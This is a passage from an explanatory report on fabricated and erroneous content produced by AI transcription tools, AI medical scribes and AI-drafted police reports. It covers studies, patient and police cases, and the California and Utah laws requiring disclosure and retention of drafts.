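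That could still be useful. If a 15-minute visit is divided into 90 ten-second segments, a reviewer would have about eight flagged segments to replay, or about 80 seconds of audio. The software would need to keep the recording at least until someone had checked the flagged segments. It would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a developer has with a downloaded copy of Whisper but not with a hosted service that returns only text.

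Jasiński and colleagues compared three types of detector. All three missed the same 12% of fabrications, nearly all of them single words such as "was" or "the", and all three caught another 39%, mostly longer inventions. An invented sentence about a drug is therefore more likely to trigger an alert than a stray word, although the team tested only business calls.

### What suppliers report about their current models

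OpenAI now recommends GPT-Transcribe, but its guides for the model give no rate for fabricated text. The 90% reduction that Salama reported applies to an older model, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, which OpenAI will shut down at the same time as hosted Whisper. Customers can't assume the improvement carries over to GPT-Transcribe.

Some customers will also lose a way to check transcripts. Hosted Whisper can timestamp each word, which lets a reviewer jump to that moment in the recording. OpenAI lists word timestamps among the features that have no direct replacement in GPT-Transcribe.

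Public comparisons of suppliers mostly use word error rates, which don't show a hospital which model invents the fewest sentences. When GPT-Transcribe came out, The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reported that it still trailed several competitors in one such ranking. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led with an error rate of 2.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small with 3.0%.

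*Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, measured fabricated text in newer models. The test used 1,000 difficult clips, including machine hum, wind and speech almost buried in noise, and counted how often each model wrote text when there was nothing to transcribe. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR both did so for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. The clips were meant to be hard even for voice activity detection, so ordinary recordings should produce lower rates.

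The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, also built a model that estimates how reliable each moment of sound is. They trained it to predict the pitch of the voice, which is absent in a whisper, and to give less weight to moments where the prediction was poor. It wrote text for 4.5% of the noise clips. On whispered Chinese it got 1.3% of characters wrong, compared with 18.9% for Whisper large-v3. Xu and colleagues designed the noise test themselves and included similar noise in the training data, so the model may do less well elsewhere. But it wrote text for fewer noise clips and transcribed faint speech more accurately than the other models in the test, so developers may not always have to sacrifice accuracy on faint speech to prevent fabricated text.

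## How often do AI scribes put invented content into medical notes?

An AI scribe can put false statements in a note even if its speech recogniser invents nothing, because the language model that turns the transcript into a note can add them.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a cough, "If it hasn't cleared up in three weeks, we'll think about an X-ray." The transcript is correct, but the model then writes "Chest X-ray ordered" under "Plan". It also adds "Chest clear" under "Examination", because the phrase is common in notes about coughs, although nobody listened to her chest. A colleague who reads the note next month will assume that somebody listened to it.

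A language model can also repair a faulty transcript, for example by inferring from context that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Ontario's health ministry, tested six products on recordings of four simulated appointments. All six wrote good to excellent notes overall, but none was consistently free of errors. Some wrote excellent notes from transcripts with minor faults, while others wrote weaker notes from better transcripts. A hospital therefore can't infer the quality of a scribe's notes from the accuracy of its transcripts.

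### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The most detailed count of errors in notes comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 177 of the 565 resulting notes (31.3%). This figure includes omissions and other mistakes as well as invented content.

None of the consultations involved real patients. British clinicians talked to actors in 57 of them, another 45 came from an American research collection, and the researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of those 40, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Those 30 did not inflate the overall failure rate, since 18.3% of their notes had a verified failure, compared with 43.4% of notes from the British recordings.

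The paper calls the products Scribes A, B and C. Scribes B and C worked from replayed audio of the consultations. Scribe A received a ready-made transcript and wrote two notes for each consultation, in different formats. Its speech recogniser therefore did not cause its errors, yet 21.3% of its notes had a verified failure. This is the clearest evidence in the study that errors can arise entirely at the note-writing stage.

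The rates for Scribes B and C were about twice as high, at 40.4% and 42.3%. Speech recognition may explain some of the gap, but the products also differ in how they write notes, and many of the errors by B and C could not have come from mishearing. The researchers warn against using the figures to rank the products.

The researchers relied on AI to find the errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject any that they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of those checked. Because several searches could find the same mistake, the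 researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

Two doctors then checked small samples without knowing what the AI reviewers had decided. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no connection to the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the doctors judged all 13 to be real errors. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or the doctors may have tended to accept whatever a checker had flagged. Because only one of the 46 answers was "no", the test can't show which explanation is right.

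Sebastian Fox, the study's lead author, lists an address at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems and could benefit from evidence that scribes need checking. The team did not test any of its own products, and it released its instructions to the models and all 618 findings, which lets others repeat the work.

### What the scribes got wrong

The researchers grouped similar findings. The table shows the seven largest groups and one small group that fit no category in their scheme.

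| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | A, B, C | An inaudible answer became a definite aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C | John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | A | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
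| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | 17 | B, C | "Yesterday" became a morning in August 2026 |
| Patient's account recorded as an examination | 42 | 10 | B, C | A note of a telephone call contained examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C | A heart tracing that nobody had yet booked became one performed that day |
| Invented or altered details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | B, C | The note mentioned disturbed sleep, which nobody had discussed |
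| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A, B | The note recorded a splint that the doctor had decided against |

In one telephone consultation, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. Scribe C still wrote a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Errors like this make the patient's report look like the doctor's observation, which a later reader would normally give more weight. They occurred in ten consultations, but the researchers could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the 142 consultations were remote.

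The withdrawn treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The doctor proposed it, then immediately corrected themselves and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", even though the transcript it received included the correction. This example comes from a single consultation, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. A false statement like this could pass an automatic fact check, because software that looked for support in the transcript would find the words "thumb spica" and might miss the correction that followed.

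Some of the medication errors could be dangerous. The false aspirin allergy appeared in a consultation about chest pain, and doctors often give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack. In another note, Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. It also changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine. The two names sound somewhat alike, so the error may have begun as a mishearing. The researchers compared the notes with the original transcripts, not with what Scribes B and C had transcribed, so they could not trace each error to one stage.

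The test itself probably caused many of the invented names and dates, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. A scribe connected to a hospital's system would often know the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues don't present the lower figure as the rate a hospital would see, because a record might not prevent all of these errors and could cause new ones.

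When the products lacked information, such as a patient's identity, they sometimes made it up instead of leaving a gap. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

Of the 618 findings, 29.3% were additions, 33.5% were incorrect statements and 23.1% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or did not fit the scheme. "One note in three" is therefore not the rate of invented content. The distinction between additions and incorrect statements is also unclear, because the researchers counted some invented dates as incorrect statements.

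### Why the same notes can score 28% or 97%

The headline rate depends heavily on what the reviewers counted as a failure. To measure this effect, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 recheck 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, under a more lenient instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

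| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of notes with a confirmed error from about 28% to 97%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the notes under the same strict instruction, it found errors in almost twice as many as Claude Opus 5 did. An equally defensible choice of reviewing model could therefore have changed the rate from one note in three to one in two.

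The instruction makes a large difference when text is under the wrong heading. The strict panel confirmed 4.3% of these suspected errors in the sample, and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. If a note lists a patient's allergy under "Plan", for example, a strict reviewer can reject the suspected error because the information is in the note, while a lenient reviewer will want it moved.

Neither figure is the true rate, because the 97% includes many faults that would never affect a patient and the 28% leaves out some errors that could. In the full study, the strict panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 4.5% of suspected cases of a plan or possibility being recorded as fact. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge how firmly the doctor meant "we'll get an ECG". The strict panel was therefore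 probably better at catching plain inventions than plans that the scribe recorded as done.

Research teams at two scribe companies have found the same effect in their own products, according to Fox and colleagues. At one company, the share of notes with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the team counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation. The other team found errors in 24.4% of notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided, so a supplier could honestly advertise either figure.

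### How other estimates compare

Other published figures for invented content range from under 2% to nearly half, largely because they measure different things. The lowest is from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The highest is from Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), who evaluated a trial in Australian outpatient clinics in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. A 2025 comparison by Palm and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe, falls in between, as do the tests of 20 products in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

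| Source | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentences in notes that contained invented content |
| Palm and colleagues | 31% for AI, 20% for physicians | Notes that reviewers marked as containing invented content |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 9 of 20 | Products that invented content in a test with two recordings |
| Memon and colleagues | 47% | Clinicians answering a survey who reported invented content |

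Asgari and colleagues work mainly at Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. In their study, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences that language models had written in notes. About 191 of those sentences (1.47%) contained invented content, and 44% of these were classed as major. The doctors also found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. The study compared versions of the company's note-writing system, so the results may not match the version that clinics use.

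A small share of sentences can affect a large share of notes. If 1.47% of sentences contain invented content, about 31% of 25-sentence notes would contain some, and about 15% would contain a major invention. The true shares are probably lower, because false sentences may cluster in the same notes. The similarity to Fox and colleagues' 31.3% is a coincidence, because their figure also includes omissions and misplaced text. Still, the calculation shows that software with a rate of 1.47% per sentence can be as reliable as software with a rate of 31% per note.

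Palm and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells AI scribe technology, compared AI notes with physicians' notes from the same appointments. Using a single yes-or-no question, reviewers marked 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes as containing invented content. A reader who saw only the 31% would overestimate how much the software had added to the existing problem.

The 20% figure may overstate how often physicians invented content. A physician can record a swollen ankle without mentioning it aloud, or copy a test result from the patient's file. A reviewer who had only the conversation could mistake either for an invention. Invented content from a scribe that also had only the conversation could not be explained this way, so the real difference between physicians and software may be larger than 11 percentage points.

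Other comparisons with human notes have had conflicting results. In the Australian trial, AI notes scored an average of 37.1 out of 40 for quality, against 34.6 for clinicians' notes of the same appointments. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate. The scores came from a senior clinician on the project team, who rated only 18 pairs of notes. A larger study that Fox and colleagues cite tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, with 30 raters who didn't know which notes came from AI. The human notes scored higher on every measure. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, which can be unreliable. When two people used it to rate 220 emergency department notes, the correlation between their scores was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in how the scores rise and fall.

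Memon and colleagues found that 47% of the staff who answered their survey reported invented content, but this gives little indication of what share of notes contained it. The authors work for the Gold Coast health service, which bought the licences and ran the 16-week trial. Of the 100 clinicians who took part, 43 answered the survey. About 20 of them reported invented content, and about four of those said it happened frequently. The invented content included medicines, drug allergies, blood pressure readings, smoking habits and details of an unrelated disease.

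The clinicians used the scribe for 7,499 consultations, or about 75 each. If all of them had used it equally often, a noticeable invention in one note in 120 would have been enough for 47% of them to see at least one. The four who saw inventions frequently must have had a much higher rate, and inventions that nobody noticed are not counted. The people who answered may also have had better or worse experiences than the 57 who did not.

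In a procurement that Ontario's Auditor General reviewed, the province's purchasing agency sent two simulated recordings to each AI scribe supplier, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Of the 20 products the agency approved, nine invented content. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or the words "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

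Each of the 20 products made one note from each of two recordings, for a total of 40 notes. Nine products had invented content in at least one note, so between 9 and 18 notes were affected, or 23% to 45%. The test may have made the products look more accurate than they are, because the suppliers made the notes themselves. They signed statements that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best result. Accuracy made up only 4% of the maximum score, so a product could do badly on it and still be approved.

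### Cases from real care

These studies count errors but do not track whether the errors affected patients' treatment. Evidence about consequences comes from individual cases, several of which became known because a patient happened to read a letter or record.

In Australia, Rebecca Green agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe at their first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read the letter her urologist had sent to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them, Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, based on Green's interview with the broadcaster ABC.

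The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription but couldn't determine how it had happened. Someone may have named another substance as a cause of the bleeding and the software mistranscribed it, or the language model may have invented the claim. Green was distressed. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs could damage her case. Gefen does not report that the error damaged her case or changed her treatment.

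The patient watchdog Healthwatch England began investigating after people told its local branches that scribes were putting errors in their records. It collected 44 accounts from members of the public who chose to respond, and published its findings in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026). One respondent, a healthcare professional, found a misdiagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. The provider eventually corrected it but described it as a typing error, and the patient called the experience "very traumatising". Another patient, who has a communication disability, found that the notes in the NHS app did not match what they remembered or had meant to say.

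More cases from Healthwatch appeared in the press on 31 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four errors:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning that there was no sign of this kind of nerve damage. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told that they had the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
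- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Only the last of these is clearly invented content. The similar drug name suggests a mishearing, and the missing instruction looks like a failure to select the right information for the summary. Either program could have lost the word "null" or added the Prozac. Stanciuc's account doesn't show which stage was at fault in any of the four cases. The person wrongly told about nerve damage received alarming news, but the descriptions of these cases don't mention any physical injury.

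The 44 accounts can't show how common such errors are, because people with a complaint had more reason to respond. One patient did report that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. In a representative survey of 4,039 adults that it commissioned, nearly 90% of those who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check its notes.

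It is clearer which stage was at fault in errors from a cardiology clinic at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, two cardiologists there, Meijer and de Jong (2026), describe using a scribe built into the hospital's record system. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". It turned nebivolol, a heart medicine, into "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun".

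Both errors started with the sound of a drug name, but the language model may have made the second one worse. "Geen lol" resembles the end of "nebivolol", while "patient reports" is a standard phrase in medical notes. Most likely, the speech recogniser misheard the name and the language model then turned the result into a proper clinical sentence.

At the same clinic, a draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about having had cancer. This was probably a note-writing error, since the model seems to have turned the patient's history into a cardiologist's advice. Meijer and de Jong caught the line and report no harm from any of these mistakes. The scribe cut their documentation time by about 30% per visit, and they still recommend it as long as the doctor reads every line before signing.

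Doctors in Australia have reported errors like the invented examinations in Fox and colleagues' test. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes examples from a webinar held by Avant, which provides doctors with legal protection. One scribe made up an entire neurological examination. Another recorded that a prescription for the contraceptive pill was for a man. The made-up examination is hard to explain as a mishearing, because an examination section contains many separate findings. "Frequent" was the doctors' impression, not a measured rate.

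An NHS case shows what can happen when a false statement stays in the record. The software summarised medical documents rather than transcribing conversations, so speech recognition can't have caused the error. Fortune (2025) reviewed the record of a patient whose summary listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with the names and doses of his medicines. He had none of these symptoms, and the details about diabetes and medicines were false. The summary gave the source of the document as "Health Hospital", on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The patient then received an invitation to a screening appointment for people with diabetes.

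## What has gone wrong in police, court, social-care and council records?

Outside medicine, the best-documented errors are in police reports that software drafts from body-camera recordings, much as an AI scribe drafts a medical note. Some AI scribes erase the recording of the consultation, but the police usually still have the footage and not the first draft.

### From body camera to police report

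The most prominent product is Draft One, from the US company Axon, which also dominates the markets for body cameras and police cloud storage. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), an officer selects a video file, the software transcribes the audio, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turns the transcript into a first-person account in the usual format of a police report. Draft One may not use OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, even though it uses GPT-4, so the failure rates from the Whisper studies may not apply. Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026).

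Draft One uses only the sound, not the video, according to a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The draft therefore contains bracketed gaps where the officer can add what the microphone couldn't pick up, such as a suspect's appearance. The officer fills in or deletes these, signs a statement that they have reviewed the report, and copies the text into the department's records system. Fradella and White note that in a trial in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of a report themselves.

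A body camera also records a lot of sound unrelated to the incident. Associated Press (2024) described a draft about a police dog's search for suspects in Oklahoma City, for which the software used all the sounds and radio chatter the microphone picked up. ACLU of Oregon cites customers' reports that Axon's product does worse in loud places and when unrelated talk, such as radio chatter, interrupts. Customers also reported worse results for long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents.

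### The officer who turned into a frog

In late October 2025, Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, Utah, told the city council about an AI-drafted report in which an officer turned into a frog and a magic book began granting wishes. *Harry Potter* had been on television in the background, and the software had included it in the account of the incident. Sever had heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, Utah, according to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025).

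FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* gives a different version, in which the report came from Heber City itself and a sergeant named the film as *The Princess and the Frog*.

The dates suggest that the story came from West Jordan, because Heber City began its trial in early November, after Sever had told the council the story. It is more likely that one story changed in the retelling than that software turned two officers into frogs within a few weeks. West Jordan's police had tested Draft One, according to KSL's *AI revolution*, while Heber City was trying both Draft One and a rival called Code Four. Neither account of the frog makes clear which product wrote the sentence, and neither prints the police report. The case is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

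If it happened roughly as Sever described, the speech recogniser may have accurately transcribed dialogue from a film on the television. The error would then have come from the language model, which treated the film as part of the incident and made the officer one of the film's characters. Removing silence from the recording would not have prevented this, because a voice activity detector would correctly mark the film's dialogue as speech.

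Draft One also had no video from which to identify the television. Code Four uses both video and audio, which might help it recognise a film, but FOX 13's account does not rule out that Code Four wrote the sentence.

Any officer who read the draft would delete the frog. A crime drama on the television could cause an error that is harder to spot. If a character shouted "He's got a gun" while police were visiting a flat, the line would seem plausible in the report, and an officer who hadn't been listening to the television might assume a neighbour had said it.

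### A threat that the woman had denied

Australia's ABC News first reported a more serious error in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were no threats. Fradella and White describe the case.

The officer was testing Draft One on a past case, so there is no sign that the false sentence affected anyone. But it is the clearest documented example of a draft police report that contradicted the recording it was based on. It is also much more dangerous than the frog error because it is believable, as a report about a hidden gun might well mention earlier threats.

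The speech recogniser may have dropped the word "no", much as an AI scribe dropped "null" from a patient's test result, or the language model may have misread a correct transcript.

The City of Boulder, Colorado, tells residents that police reports drafted with Axon's Draft One can contain errors and that officers must review them. Officers in Lafayette tested Form One, a newer Axon product, for seven months, and one wrote in an email that "it has inaccuracies that I will have to edit". Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes the email from a Forbes investigation based on public records.

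These cases show that false statements appear in drafts. They don't show how often this happens, and in none of them is a false statement known to have reached a final report that was then used against a suspect. Officers, like clinicians, can complain only about errors they notice.

### How carefully officers check

Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages Draft One at Axon, told KSL that the company had "effectively turned off the creativity" in the language model and instructed it to keep to the facts. That may reduce embellishment, but it would do little about the film or the missing "no", because a model that sticks to a misleading transcript will repeat what is wrong with it.

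The main safeguard is therefore the officer's review. Axon offers departments a setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft, and officers can't continue until they have corrected them. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used the setting during a 90-day trial of Draft One. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told the Park Record that it forced deputies to read the report and check it for accuracy. It also reduced the time savings, and the office decided not to buy the software.

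Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever said he hadn't known about it. He relied on later checks by a supervisor, who must review each report for completeness and accuracy, and by the records department, which sometimes sends reports back. Those reviewers would question a frog in a report, but they would have no reason to question a mention of a previous threat unless they watched the footage.

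An officer can find a deliberately absurd sentence without listening to the recording, so passing the test shows that the officer read the draft, not that they checked its accuracy. Software can also fail to make officers read the draft. According to emails that EFF obtained, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the software's safeguards at least three times.

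The search in Oklahoma City lasted nearly an hour, and the sergeant would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing it up. Checking the draft against the whole recording at normal speed would have taken him longer than writing the report himself. Officers who save time with these drafts must therefore check them partly from memory, which is probably good enough for who was arrested but less reliable for what a witness said in passing.

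In May 2026, Sever was still pleased with the technology. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), he said that reports that used to take an hour now took about ten minutes, and that the AI reports he had reviewed were better than his officers' earlier ones. (Heber City helps to fund KPCW.) Urgent calls can interrupt his officers while they are writing, so he may be right that the AI drafts are more complete. But a reader can judge whether a report is detailed and well organised without knowing whether every detail is correct.

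Fradella and White conclude that the early evidence is unpromising on both speed and accuracy. A University of South Carolina study found little time saved. Spitzer-Williams responded to KSL that the study had not yet been peer reviewed and did not consider officers' own accounts. One West Jordan officer told KSL that he saved 20 to 30 minutes per report. These results may all be accurate, since departments differ in how long their reports are and how closely officers check them.

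### Why nobody can tell who wrote a sentence

Suppose the false threat had survived review and a defence lawyer had found it by watching the footage. The lawyer could show that the sentence was wrong. But if the officer said the software had written it, nobody could check, because Draft One does not save the draft.

As soon as the officer copies the text and closes the window, the original disappears. EFF found no record of which words came from the software and which from the officer. At a public discussion of the product, an Axon manager said the company designed it this way because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a department uses Axon's own records system, that system stores only the version the officer submits.

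Axon defends the design by comparing it with ordinary police writing. In a statement in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company said that departments have long kept only the final, approved report and not the edits. Another Axon manager said that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft either.

EFF objects that a word processor contains only the officer's own thoughts, while Draft One adds text from a second party. This is the stronger argument, because an officer's discarded first draft is a witness's earlier attempt to describe what happened, but Draft One's text does not come from a witness. If a sentence the software wrote turns out to be false, a court needs to know whether the officer ever believed it. This also matters to the officer, since police forces can punish official dishonesty severely, while an officer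 who overlooked a software error has only been careless.

Running the footage through Draft One again would not settle the question. Language models can produce different text from the same input, and Axon may have changed the software since. If the false sentence appeared again, that would be good evidence that the software produced it the first time. If it didn't, the software could still have produced it originally, just as Whisper fabricated different endings to the clip about bread and peanut butter in runs a month apart.

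The table assumes that the recording captured the moment in dispute.

| What survives | Can someone disprove a false sentence? | Can someone tell whether the software or the officer wrote it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and first draft | Yes | Yes |
| Recording only | Yes | No |
| First draft only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Draft One's default design puts a department in the second row. Even in the first row, an investigator would also need the transcript to tell whether the speech recogniser or the language model made a mistake.

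Axon keeps a log of who used Draft One, when they used it and which recording they chose, but the log doesn't contain the text. At the time of EFF's investigation, departments also had trouble finding reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, because staff could search for the sentence naming Draft One at the end of each report. Axon has since added a way to export the number of drafts each officer generates and submits.

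These tools can help a department count AI-assisted reports. But the department can't tell how often, if ever, officers correct the software, because it has no drafts to compare with the final reports.

### The California and Utah laws

California now requires police to keep AI-generated drafts of their reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, as Police1 reported in *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the legal guide *SB 524*, it applies when AI automatically drafts a report from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation.

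Every page of such a report must name the program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must also sign it. According to a California State Senate press release, the police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and identify the footage it was based on.

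The California Legislature defined a "first draft" as the initial document or narrative that AI alone produces, so a department can't comply by saving a version that the officer has already corrected. Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's official statement, which protects officers from having the software's errors treated as their own testimony. Public defenders sponsored the bill, but this provision could help an honest officer as much as a defendant.

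EFF pointed out in July 2025 that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the bill. The company would have to change the product to save drafts in California, and that version could presumably save them for departments elsewhere too.

Utah has also acted. EFF described a Utah bill that would make police disclose when AI had generated a report, but did not mention any duty to keep the draft. After California's law passed, EFF urged other states to follow California and Utah and adopt stronger rules. Police1 calls California the first state to require disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with EFF's account. The duty to keep drafts is the more important difference between the two states for anyone trying to trace a false sentence.

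### When a judge could not rely on the report

In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man arrested for drink-driving. The police report disclosed the use of AI, but nobody could tell what the AI had written. Hatchett (2026) reports in *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* that the judge said the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine probable cause, meaning whether there was good reason to believe the man had committed the crime.

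Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026) gives the same reason for the release. Accounts differ on whether the case is over. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) describes the charges as dismissed, but ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that the judge did not rule out the case returning to court. The Phoenix Focal also names the software as Truleo, a competitor of Draft One.

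None of these reports identifies a false sentence. The police report may have been accurate, in which case a possibly drunk driver went free because the court couldn't tell how much of the account came from the officer. The known risk of fabricated text can therefore do harm even when a record contains none, because it makes accurate records harder to trust.

The court raised the same concern about a domestic violence arrest in the town of Gilbert, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). County prosecutors then circulated suggested wording for disclosures. Grigg obtained an email on the subject that went to police agencies (*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, 2026).

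Better wording in the disclosure may satisfy a judge who wants to know what the software did in general, but it can't show who wrote a particular sentence. California requires a sentence stating that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". That would leave an Arizona judge with much the same doubt, but a California court could ask for the first draft.

Prosecutors elsewhere disagree about whether to accept these reports. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, they refuse any police narrative written with the help of AI, though they hope to rely on such reports in future. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County in Utah, told KSL that his office accepts them. He argued that a human has reviewed each report, that it carries a disclaimer about the use of AI, and that it is not itself evidence, since lawyers can check it against the footage.

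### What a false entry can do

Gill is right that footage makes a false police report easier to disprove than a false medical note whose audio is gone, but only if somebody watches the footage. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, Fradella and White note, so the police report guides the charges and plea negotiations and is often the main account that anyone uses to resolve a case. A defendant might accept a deal because the report includes a threat that nobody made, and the recording that disproves it might never be played in court.

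David Ferguson, who heads an association of defence lawyers in Utah, told the Park Record that it would be unethical for a lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value. Lawyers would have to check even basic details against the footage in more and more cases. This would add to the work of public defenders, many of whom already have too much, and some would inevitably check less than they should.

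Ferguson also worries that officers will absorb details from a draft they read, as people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations. By default, officers using Draft One sign a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection. If the draft has changed that recollection, an officer could sign sincerely and later repeat the software's mistake under oath. No experiment on police officers supports this specific claim in Ferguson's account, but the possibility is a reason to have officers write down the main facts before they see a draft.

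A false sentence in a court transcript would look like part of a witness's testimony, and an appeal judge who wasn't at the hearing might rely on it. Mei and colleagues warn about court reporting, but they tested transcription of research interviews, so their work doesn't document an error in a court record.

The Associated Press reported that a researcher had personally inspected transcripts of public meetings and found fabricated text in eight of ten. This does not show that any false sentence reached a council's official minutes. A false sentence in the minutes could attribute a promise or an admission to a councillor who never made it. But many people attend these meetings, and councillors can usually correct the minutes before approving them, so a false statement about a controversial vote would probably not last long.

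The same kind of error in a social-care file could be harder to challenge than the false threat in the police draft. Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "He has never hit the children", and the software leaves out "never". The note would then record an allegation of violence, and a colleague taking over the case might rely on it when deciding whether the children were safe at home. The police officer could check the footage, but the mother may have spoken to the social worker alone. If the social worker's team had deleted the audio, she would have only her own memory as evidence that the note was wrong.

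## Why is an invented sentence hard to catch once the audio is gone?

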